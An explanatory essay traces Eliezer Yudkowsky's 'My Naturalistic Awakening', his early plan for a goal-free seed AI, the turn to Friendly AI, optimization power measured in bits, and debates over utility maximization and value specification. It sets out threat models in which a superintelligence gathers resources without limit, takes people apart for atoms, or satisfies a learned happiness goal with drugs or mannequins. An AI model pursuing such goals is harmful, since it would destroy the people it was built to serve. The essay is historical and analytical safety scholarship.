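# Yudkowsky's "My Naturalistic Awakening" and the turn to precise Friendly AI

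## What Yudkowsky believed about AI before late 2002

"My Naturalistic Awakening" is an autobiographical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, published on 25 September 2008 on the rationality blog Overcoming Bias. In it, he describes how, around late 2002, he came to see intelligence as a physical process that steers the future, and then realized that an AI he had once meant to build would have destroyed humanity. By 2002 he had already spent about two years on what he called Friendly AI, his term both for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and for the work of designing one. He did that work at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he helped found in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

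The essay is the eighth of twelve posts that Yudkowsky later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). In them he refers to his past selves by year, as Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on. The three posts just before this essay describe what those selves believed; GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror site, dates them to 19, 23 and 24 September. The later book edition changes some of the wording; for example, "the Singularity" becomes "the intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky wrote from memory, which he warned readers is fallible, and said that rereading his old work was "too much pain". Much of that work survives in mailing-list archives and copies of his early web pages, and his recollections agree with it on most points.

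### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human, an idea he got from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky (1998) writes in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he decided how to spend his life as soon as he read one page of Vinge in a library book. At first he was simply sure that superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human, would be ethical. Eliezer1997 wanted an inescapable argument for this, and *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, the first of the three posts, reconstructs that argument.

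It starts from the question whether life has any meaning. Eliezer1997 said he did not know. But suppose it has none. Then, he reasoned, every outcome has a utility of zero. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes ranked better, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. If *p* is the probability that life has meaning, the expected utility of an action A comes to:

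EU(A) = *p* × EU(A, if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero for every action, so it cannot favor one action over another. *p* multiplies the first term of every action equally, so its size does not affect which action is best. As long as *p* is above zero, one should act as if life has meaning. Yudkowsky was already reasoning this way in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless but declined to worry about it, because the possibility "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

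The next premise was that humans could not find out what the meaning was. They had argued about it for 2,500 years, so the problem was probably too hard for them and a superintelligence would have to solve it. The last premise, which Eliezer1997 hardly noticed he was using, was that a superintelligence that discovered the right thing to do would do it. So if anything was right, building a superintelligence was. If someone objected that it would wipe out humanity, he answered that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case the objector had no grounds for saying that one shouldn't build it.

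The arithmetic is correct, since a case in which all outcomes tie cannot affect a choice. But Yudkowsky later saw that he had been thinking of utility as a kind of stuff that things contain in different amounts. A utility function only describes how outcomes rank and how far apart they are. Its zero point is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every outcome changes no decision. A world in which everything is hugely and equally meaningful would therefore have no more effect on a choice than a meaningless one. He should have seen from this that "utility zero" was a poor translation of "life is meaningless".

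His other, more damaging mistake was to think of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He therefore assumed that an argument able to compel every possible mind would be what humans mean by "right". The proof doesn't support this assumption. There might be no such argument, or it might compel minds to do something horrible. Replying to readers on Overcoming Bias in 2008, he called his mistake a mind projection fallacy, which means taking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world. Right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, and he had taken this for a fact like any other.

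Yudkowsky prided himself on finding flaws, but he missed these flaws partly because he thought he had proved that the meaningless case was not worth considering, and so felt no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He also judges that he attacked other people's positions much harder than his own, and his early messages make this plausible. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he defended the maxim "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong" by arguing that a single flaw is enough to destroy a chain of reasoning.

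Eliezer1997 knew the standard objection that no "ought" follows from pure logic, since one can derive an "ought" only from another "ought". He replied that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, because a real thing can only come from another real thing. He concluded that consciousness, existence and morality were three hard problems and were probably linked. For example, the felt quality of pleasure was one of the best candidates for something intrinsically desirable, so perhaps nobody could understand morality without first understanding consciousness. He thought consciousness could not arise from any computation and had to involve new physics, probably quantum mechanics, perhaps with time loops from general relativity, which the human brain used but could not understand. He saw this as one more reason to hand the whole problem to a superintelligence. The 1998 analysis agrees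 with this memory at least in part, since pleasure is also the most likely candidate for an objective goal there.

### A goal system without human goals

Yudkowsky proposed building his 1997 argument into the goal system of a seed AI, one that begins below human level and repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter. The goal system is the part of an AI design that determines what the AI tries to bring about. He announced the design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in a September 1998 mailing-list post. The design's table of contents includes "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", which refers to the fictional rules that forbid Isaac Asimov's robots to harm people.

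The fullest short statement is in *Re: FAQ Additions* (1999), a message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI starts with no goals. It considers two possibilities, that at least one goal has a nonzero value and that all goals have a value of zero. If all goals have a value of zero, no option is better than another, so the AI can act as if some goal has a nonzero value without having to believe it. This gives the AI a goal, G, though it doesn't know what G is. If it knows that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it will put a positive value on thinking about G. Yudkowsky called goals of this kind "Interim" because the AI would pursue them only until it discovered the real one.

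He contrasted them with "Arbitrary" goals, which programmers impose at startup. He thought programmers would need to pile up special-case code and monitoring to protect an imposed goal, but could support an Interim goal by explaining it to the AI. He also expected imposed goals to collapse as the AI grew smarter. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave an 85% probability that the rational goals were certain to win beyond some point. He also warned there that programming human goals into an AI was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried", a safety rule that forbade more or less what he later spent his career trying to do.

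Yudkowsky's 2008 account simplifies his earlier view on one point. In March 1999, he said in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that he had separated the Interim system from objective morality. The AI needed only to assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", to which one could add "to the AI". This assumption is weaker than the universal rightness described in the 2008 account. It also removes the reason to expect the result to be good for anyone other than the AI, which he does not seem to have noticed.

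Bostrom had pressed him on this a few months earlier, in a message of December 1998. He argued that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If the survival of people now alive also matters morally, then it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that greatly improved their chances. Yudkowsky replied the same day that if this really was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so humans could leave it to them. He admitted that humanity would be in serious trouble if morality turned out not to bind them, but he saw no way to find out except by building one. He said he was in a hurry because the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

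*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to kill everyone, and that AI had to arrive before nanotechnological war did. He expected a private team to be too slow, so he wanted an open-source AI architecture and an industry around it that would grow as fast as the Web had. Once the pieces were in place, he told a mailing list in August 1999, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

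In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. He saw the danger to people but no danger that a superintelligence would do the wrong thing, so the deaths did not count against the plan. In 2008 he remembered having treated any movement toward superintelligence as a pure good "without a hint of danger", which makes his earlier view sound more naive and much less chilling than it was.

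### The doubt of 2000

*That Tiny Note of Discord*, the second of the three posts, describes how this began to change. In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. His ready answer was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it would not be particularly right to respect their preferences either.

But he saw that this did not settle the matter. People who believe they have such preferences already have a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect those preferences. The resulting conflict over the Singularity could hinder building the AI even if life does have meaning. Yudkowsky hated the idea of anyone fighting over the Singularity, and his proof was supposed to have shown that there was nothing to fight over. He also thought of Brian Atkins, the Institute's first funder, who would presumably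 rather not die, whether or not life has meaning. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this preference.

Yudkowsky asked what "fallback morality" to build into the AI in case superintelligences did not derive motives from pure logic. He regarded this as a fix for a minor problem, but it made him think for the first time about how to specify a morality technically, without relying on a mysterious rightness. In his view, doing this mattered far more than his reasons for doing it.

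Yudkowsky described this change in *Re: Goals* on 14 September 2000. He wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there is no "meaning of life". He had adopted the same two-part scheme for his own goals, and took this as some evidence that it would be stable in an AI. He also wrote that he needed to make a web page about Friendly AI.

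Dan Fabulich, a correspondent on the same list, had made a similar but more general point eighteen months earlier, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He pointed out that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" leave out goals that have value to only one agent. Such goals do not cancel out. If Fabulich puts a negative value on an AI's breaking him down for spare parts, he should not support building that AI, whatever value the AI puts on doing so. Yudkowsky replied within hours that the section Fabulich was criticizing was out of date, but he did not address the point about whether to support the project. It is unclear whether he remembered the exchange in 2000. In his 2008 account, he describes the idea as simply occurring to him.

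### *Creating Friendly AI*

The patch grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly 280-page document that the Institute launched on 15 June 2001. In it Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail in the long run, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. He spent much of the text arguing against attributing human psychology to machines. He held that selfishness and the urge to rebel come from human evolution, and that an AI would not have them unless someone put them there.

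Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as evidence about what they were trying to describe, rather than as final, so that it could correct their errors. A perfect AI would do the Friendly thing even if one programmer got it wrong, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them did. He considered the skeptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computing hardware. He replied that the story is persuasive only because everyone who hears it knows that this behavior is unfriendly. That knowledge depends on complicated machinery in human heads, and an AI that fully understood the machinery might need no compromises in its design.

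This was very different from "No Asimov Laws". Yet in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, the third post, Yudkowsky says that he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The opening of the 2001 document doesn't suggest this. He wrote there that the future of humanity was at stake and that failure could do unlimited harm. Perhaps he held both views at once. The contingency plan made it easier for him to change his mind, since doubting the 1997 argument no longer meant having no plan. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance.

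By his own later standards, Yudkowsky should have stopped and rethought everything that rested on the old assumption. Instead, he still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money, and he repeated his old arguments against government control of technology. In the policy section of *Creating Friendly AI*, the headings for regulation and relinquishment (choosing not to develop a technology at all) each have a minus sign.

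The only change of strategy he credits to Eliezer2001 is dropping the open-source project, and even this may have had little to do with safety. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding, he gave a different reason, that he now thought a small private team might manage a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. If that proved too optimistic, the open-source plan would still be "a valid fallback". Because such revisions were small, he never had to ask whether the original idea had been sound, and in 2002 he still thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

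## Intelligence as a process that steers the future

The idea that changed Yudkowsky's mind came out of work on a different subject. On 7 April 2002 he told two mailing lists that a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) was online. It was a chapter for a book, not published until 2007, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to handle the full range of tasks that humans can. He had high hopes for the chapter. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he called it the Singularity Institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence.

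The chapter contrasts evolution with human designers. Natural selection keeps a new gene only if the gene helps right away, even if it would be useful later. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an eye that needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each part depends on a separate gene and a fifth of the population carries each gene, only one individual in 3,125 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5) is born with a complete eye. Complicated organs therefore have to evolve one useful addition at a time, with each addition spreading through the species before the next can build on it. A human designer can plan all five parts in advance and put them in together.

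Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced brains that do. Yudkowsky still found this "reasonably shattering" in 2008, but by then he also thought that seeing only evolution and intelligence had limited him, as if he had divided all fruit into apples and strawberries.

### Gilliam's question

Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI was very similar to his view of intelligence in general. The chapter divides the mind into five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), and Yudkowsky had described these levels in human thinking without proposing different ones for an AI. This raised the question of whether he was staying too close to the human design. The comment must have been awkward for Yudkowsky, who had spent much of *Creating Friendly AI* arguing against attributing human psychology to machines.

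Yudkowsky called the alternative the "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that, even if it was possible in theory, it was probably too difficult for human engineers because they could not understand something so alien while building it. An example in the chapter helps explain his caution. Humans seem to have a brain area specialized for recognizing faces, and there was some evidence that the same area helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. An engineer who left it out of an AI as a human quirk might therefore lose something important.

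In 2008 Yudkowsky called his reply to Gilliam an excuse. He argued that people who really understand how something works can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, and that people think a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight. One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* asked whether he now thought engineers could create a Completely Alien Mind Design, and whether he had a feasible one. He didn't address either question in his replies in the thread.

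### The third case

A science-fiction story that Yudkowsky was trying to write, and had still not finished in 2008, finally loosened his attachment to the human design. The story involved something like an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome happen by physical effect, without thought or evolution. He had described one in an earlier post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A reader on GreaterWrong summarizes the device as resetting the universe over and over until the outcome occurs.

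Suppose the owner sets the pump to get ten heads from ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance is 1 in 1,024, so the pump will need 1,024 runs on average, and the owner will remember only the last one. The device contains no model of a coin. In the story, Yudkowsky reasoned backward that if C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen first, and so does A, which leads to B. To someone watching, A would look like a step someone had taken to get C.

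Yudkowsky now had three cases to compare: human intelligence, natural selection and his plot device. When he had only the first two, he had treated them as opposites. With the third, he had to ask what they all had in common. His answer was that each is an optimization process, "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

The fictional pump let him separate things that he had always seen together, though it couldn't give him evidence about real minds. It has no foresight and no population of competing genes, so whatever it shares with brains and with evolution has to be something else.

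Yudkowsky already had part of the idea in the 2002 draft, where he wrote that intelligence requires an organism to choose between futures by choosing actions according to their results. But he treated this as one feature among many, and he warned readers that he was "biased against the search for a single essence of intelligence". He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything a mind does. The concept of an optimization process describes what intelligence does to the world but leaves open how a brain or a program does it, so it isn't a principle of that kind. As he said in the chapter, knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

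The draft also helps date the insight. Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure in what order things happened, "let alone what year", and one commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier. If Gilliam's question about the draft came before the story, as Yudkowsky recounts in the essay, the insight can't be older than April 2002.

### Why "achieving goals" was not enough

Many AI researchers had already defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems or achieve goals. Yudkowsky mentions a collection of 71 definitions by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, but says that squeezing the future is a less obvious answer than it seems, and that it was not the same answer to his past selves, at least. "Electrons have no goals", he writes. When people imagine a goal, they also imagine someone who wants it, and then expect other things that come with wanting in humans.

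Yudkowsky lists several ways of talking about goals that sound sensible for an agent but don't fit the Outcome Pump. People argue about whether some goals are better than others, or about the wisdom needed to judge between them. They speak of a system that deliberately changes its goals, of the free will it needs to choose a plan, or of an AI that realizes its goals aren't what its programmers meant. An Outcome Pump set to ten heads has no part that could recognize ten heads as a silly thing to want, or realize that its owner would have preferred tails.

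The last item on his list comes close to the AI he had hoped for in *Creating Friendly AI*, which would correct its programmers' errors. The pump suggests that someone has to build the correcting machinery, because steering alone doesn't include it, but it doesn't prove that such an AI is impossible. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complains that people misread the post as claiming that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding human values. He says the pump is meant to show how complex human values are, and isn't itself about an AI. That complexity matters for what one has to get an AI to want.

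One commenter asked why Yudkowsky called this awakening "naturalistic", since nothing in his earlier view seemed non-naturalistic. The question is fair, since even his theory of consciousness had relied on new physics and not on souls. His replies in the thread don't answer it, but the essay partly does. He says he saw through the word "mind" to a physical process that ends up squeezing its future just by obeying the laws of physics, and smartness became "no longer a property, but an engine". He had presumably believed all along that minds were physical, but he had reasoned about them in terms such as "smart", "goal" and above all "right" without ever trying to explain those terms physically. That made it easy to assume that a smart enough mind would recognize the right goal.

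He adds that he saw at the same moment why a mind has to give off waste heat. A month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he explained this with a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether the switch is at 1 or 0. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that one bit of disorder go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of heat that escapes into space. The person who sets the switch cares about it but not about the photon, so the part of the world that matters to them can become more orderly even though the total disorder does not fall.

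Yudkowsky now pictured a loop in which sensory information comes in and motor instructions go out. In between, a model connects possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function ranks the outcomes. Looking back at the AI he had designed as Eliezer1997, he admitted to himself for the first time that it would definitely have wiped out humanity, and for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as "computers without programs to run" and stored energy with no use. He had missed this for six years. The essay ends with "I've been stupid". One reader complained that it never properly connects the revelation to the conclusion about the old design, and the essay does go very fast at this point.

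### Optimization in bits

"Squeezing the future" sounds like something one could measure, and *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes how. One needs a list of possible outcomes and the process's ranking of them. Let *N* be the number of possible outcomes, and *n* the number that rank at least as high as the one that happened, counting that one. Then:

optimization power = log₂(*N* / *n*)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 4 of them rank at least as high as the one achieved. A random pick would do this well once in 256 tries, so the process has exerted log₂(1024 / 4) = 8 bits of optimization. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that rank high enough. The Outcome Pump with its ten coins exerts 10 bits, since only one of the 1,024 possible sequences is acceptable.

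The number depends on the ranking. If a rock lies on one of 1,024 equal patches of ground and the ranking puts that patch first, then *n* is 1 and the rock has exerted 10 bits, more than the process in the first example. If the ranking is reversed, the same rock has exerted none. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), which appeared twelve days before the awakening essay. Hanson wrote that one can explain any behavior as optimizing something unless one limits the preferences a thing might have. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

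Yudkowsky answered that attributing preferences to something is justified only if it helps us make predictions in advance. In terms of message length, telling someone which of 1,024 patches the rock prefers takes 10 bits, and it saves only the 10 bits needed to tell them where the rock is. Telling them that a chess player wants to win takes far fewer bits than it saves, because it helps to predict thousands of games.

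A second condition is needed because some things are predictable without wanting anything. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts the result as well as "it wants to land heads" and is simpler. Describing a process as optimization is more useful when we can disturb the process and still predict where it will end up, even though we can't predict what it will do next. If a driver's usual road is closed, a neighbor may not know which side street the driver will take but still be fairly sure the car will reach the office.

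Yudkowsky accepts that this test depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict humans as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention their preferences. This fits rather badly with the essay, which treated optimization as the physical reality behind the word "mind". Under this test the steering is real enough, but calling it steering is partly a convenience for observers who can't follow the physics in detail.

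Other objections concern what the number leaves out. Legg pointed out that a target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the whole space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger one in a small space can be almost impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Another reader, Tim Tyler, noted that if one ignores time and resources, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky answered by separating power from intelligence. A person who loses their arms and legs has less power to shape the world, but intelligence, in his view, is how efficiently something uses the time, computing resources, senses and limbs it has. This answers Tyler's point but doesn't provide a way to measure efficiency.

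The formula also needs a baseline, because *N* / *n* treats all outcomes as equally likely. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, asks what a "random try" means. If the top 4 outcomes in the example would have come about half the time anyway, the process should score 1 bit, not 8. A high score also doesn't always indicate an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a case where we know that any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that there is no optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

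Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) avoids both the ranking and the baseline. Flint calls a system optimizing if it tends to move toward a small set of configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. The rock fails this test because it stays wherever a kick leaves it. A ball in a valley passes, so the definition includes many things nobody would call intelligent.

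### Does every mind maximize utility?

In the comments on the awakening essay, a reader called Roko congratulated Yudkowsky on thinking about minds naturalistically but objected that he had got carried away. Roko took "optimization process" to mean an expected utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. He said that his own mind didn't work that way and that he had seen no evidence that minds become utility maximizers as they modify themselves. He also argued that we shouldn't build such an agent just because it is easy to describe mathematically.

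Legg replied that Roko's mind surely tries to direct the future into states that Roko prefers. Roko agreed, but said this is a much weaker property than having a single utility function that governs everything an agent does. An agent can sometimes bring about what it prefers without such a function. He knew of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. But he thought it assumed a fixed list of possible outcomes, which a mind that keeps getting smarter will outgrow. He had argued similarly under *Optimization* that an adult may value mathematical elegance for its own sake, while a three-year-old can't even express that value.

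Richard Hollerith then asked him to produce a mind that does not maximize utility. Roko offered a program for a toy universe with two states:

1. Output A.
2. Output B.
3. Go back to step 1.

No ranking of the two states explains why the program alternates between them. If one is better, the program should stop there. If they are equally good, the ranking gives it no reason to choose alternating over any other behavior.

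Legg suggested a utility function that gives 1 to alternating between A and B, and 0 to everything else. Another reader wrote this as a formula that takes the states in pairs and gives the maximum score for B followed by A. (Roko's program starts with A, so it would score zero if the pairs are counted from its first output, but swapping the letters fixes this.) Roko answered that he had meant utility functions over states of the universe, while these were over histories, which are whole sequences of states. Every agent, and even the rock, trivially maximizes some utility function over histories, namely the one that gives 1 to the history of everything it ever does and 0 to all others.

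A reader named Carl asked who had ever proposed ranking single states. Even someone who cares only about pleasure would not value a snapshot of the universe, because pleasure takes time. Carl was right that it is normal to rank histories, but this doesn't answer Roko's point about triviality. The test that Yudkowsky published the following month answers it better. The alternating program is like the coin that always lands heads. The description "It prints A, then B, and repeats" predicts everything the program will do, and a utility function adds nothing. So Roko was right not to count the program as a maximizer in any useful sense, although its behavior fits a utility function.

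When Yudkowsky joined in, he gave up the claim that Roko was attacking. Not all minds are good optimizers, he wrote, and "humans in particular are hacks". He thought it should be obvious that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximizers. He also acknowledged that some problems in Friendly AI, such as how to preserve people's self-determination, were hard to state in those terms. "Still," he wrote, "the insight is the insight." This position seems reasonable, because his conclusion about his old design doesn't need every mind to have a utility function, only that someone could build a machine that steers by one.

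The argument over histories has gone on ever since, mostly as a dispute over "coherence theorems", the family of results to which von Neumann and Morgenstern's belongs. The usual illustration is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a little for each swap until they have what they started with and less money. But some preferences only look circular. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined a jailer who comes by every few hours and offers a prisoner food, water or a good book. A prisoner who picks a different one each time isn't being inconsistent, because food is worth less to someone who has just eaten. The apparent inconsistency disappears when the outcomes are described in enough detail. Critics of the theorems reply that enough detail can remove any inconsistency, so saying that an agent maximizes utility no longer rules anything out.

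The claim can regain content if it is about what happens inside the agent. *Secrets of the eliminati*, a later post, compares a utility-maximizing AI, whose goals are actual lines in its program, with a robot that seems to have the goal of minimizing the amount of blue in the world. The robot's code contains nothing that looks like a goal. An observer attributes a goal to it by generalizing from a few cases, and can easily generalize wrongly. Philosophers still disagree about whether humans are more like the AI or the robot.

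Roko's remaining doubt was whether minds turn into maximizers as they improve. Some of the 2008 commenters expected AIs to come closer to the ideal than animals do, because they would have more computing power and waste less of it. Another expected "a mass of hacks that work", because any real machine has to take shortcuts, and working out which ones are worth taking also uses computing power. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses people who describe minds as collections of "shards", values that particular situations trigger. He thinks they have been so keen to refute the utility maximizer that they neglect how rational agents could emerge from such collections. For example, ordinary human moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something strongly utilitarian. So at least part of a mind can become more like a maximizer, but we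 can't tell from this example how often that happens or whether the rest of the mind follows.

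## Why a steering process seemed to demand precisely specified values

Eliezer2001 had treated Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought that if you knew design Y would be Friendly, and didn't know whether design X would be, you ought to build Y. But he was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into something as pointless as paperclips. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he lost this doubt once he thought of a mind as a steering process. A mind could be "an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere", depending on its utility function.

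The essay then concludes, without giving the steps in between, that his old design would have killed everyone. People kept asking for those steps. One of them was Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who chaired the company Novamente. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he complained to Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, that nobody at the Institute had written a clear argument for its "Scary Idea", his name for the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill all humans. Muehlhauser replied that he had "the same complaint" about the Institute's main positions.

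The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from the essay, two posts that followed within ten days, and messages Yudkowsky sent to mailing lists in 2003 and 2006. None of these sources presents the argument as a list.

1. A powerful AI joins a model of the world, which predicts what each action would lead to, to a ranking of outcomes, and it acts to bring about outcomes that rank high.
2. The ranking can be anything, and getting better at steering does not correct it.
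3. The outcomes that humans would value are a small part of what is possible.
4. Once an AI is far more powerful than humans, nobody can undo a mistake in its ranking.
5. A vague design gives no reason to expect that the AI's ranking will favor outcomes in that small part.

So nobody should build such an AI without understanding why its design must lead to outcomes that humans would value.

### What the 1997 design would have done

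The 1997 design deliberately left the ranking blank, with an unknown goal G for the AI to discover. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how this leads to a universe full of generic tools, but one can infer the steps.

Suppose the AI considers two equally likely candidates for G: that there should be as many statues as possible, or as few as possible. Building a statue scores +1 if the first is right and −1 if the second is, so on average it scores 0. Building a power station scores above 0 either way, since energy helps with both making and destroying statues. The same is true of computers and raw materials. With thousands of candidates, the AI still has a reason to gather means, but hardly any reason to settle on an end. If there is no G to find, it keeps searching and gathering forever, without ever using what it gathers for an end.

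This design assigns no value to people. The AI might keep them as evidence about G until it could get better evidence from machines made of their atoms. Eliezer1997 had relied on the AI to discover what was right and then do it, but he had built nothing that would make this happen.

Yudkowsky uses the word "definitely" for the outcome, but only so far as the design was coherent enough to talk about. That qualification matters because the statue example depends on the AI giving opposite goals equal weight, and a program that never managed to weigh its candidates might have done nothing. It is safer to say that the design gave people no protection than to predict what it would have built.

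### Are some goals too stupid for a superintelligence?

Goertzel doubted that a highly intelligent system could have just any goal. He defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition an AI could be brilliant at reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But he felt that this was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and hoped that a better account of intelligence would explain why. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. He thought a machine with this goal would be unlikely to change it, because it would judge any change by its current goal and foresee fewer Mickey Mouses.

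Goertzel's better argument was about engineering. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system may run partly on implicit processes that interact with the world, which may cause its goals to drift. He thought an intelligent system free to revise its top-level goals based on experience would be very unlikely to end up wanting Mickey Mouses. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that the Institute had no rigorous argument that such a single-minded system was possible in the real world. When the two resumed in April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser still couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid. One commenter on *Part 2* thought Goertzel never gave a decent reply.

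Goal drift wouldn't make a vague design much safer, even if Goertzel is right about it. Goals that drift away from Mickey Mouse wouldn't necessarily drift toward anything humans want, and a system could lose good goals in the same way. The designers would then have to understand both the AI's initial ranking and how it will change.

### How small is the target?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls trying to explain to other would-be AGI builders "the smallness of the target in the search space". They would ask how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

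He thinks the target is small because human values have many parts, and losing one can ruin the result. One of his examples is a future without boredom, which might consist of a single excellent experience repeated forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this example in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) and connects it with "extremal Goodhart", the problem that two rankings can agree closely on familiar cases and disagree completely on extreme ones. Among the lives people lead now, for instance, the more pleasant ones are often the better ones. But if an AI searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one with the most pleasure, it may find something that we wouldn't call a life.

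Carlsmith then argues that if every small difference in values is fatal under extreme optimization, most humans are "paperclippers" relative to each other. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a perfect life inside a simulation, but Yudkowsky thinks such futures have lost almost everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might split over slightly different definitions of pleasure, and each group would find the others' ideal universe worthless. Carlsmith calls the idea that everyone would agree after enough reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold the extreme view, and he himself thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips.

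This is a good reason to reject the idea that an AI's values must be exactly right. The argument for precision doesn't depend on that idea, because a target large enough to include most people's values could still be tiny compared with everything an AI might bring about. But the larger the target, the more plausible it is that a rough method could hit it.

### Teaching an AI to like smiles

If AIs improve slowly, people have more chances to notice a mistake and fix it. But Yudkowsky wrote on 10 May 2003 that he was concerned with AIs that rapidly improve themselves into superintelligences. Programs that had major social effects but could not do this were "not the kind of AI I worry about". One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* objected to thinking about the future in "binary" terms, as if humanity must either win or lose everything.

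Yudkowsky's message was a reply to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, who wanted governments to regulate AI. In *Super-intelligent machines* (2001), Hibbard also suggested making AI safe by building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values.

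On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could meet its goal with a happiness drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people with dolls, so slow progress might not expose the mistake in time. Hibbard answered the next day that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and learns that happiness goes with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He compared this to a baby, who loves its mother for her touch, warmth and milk, and whose simple values grow into much richer ones as it learns. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, he said, and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard took for granted everything that evolution has already built into a baby's brain.

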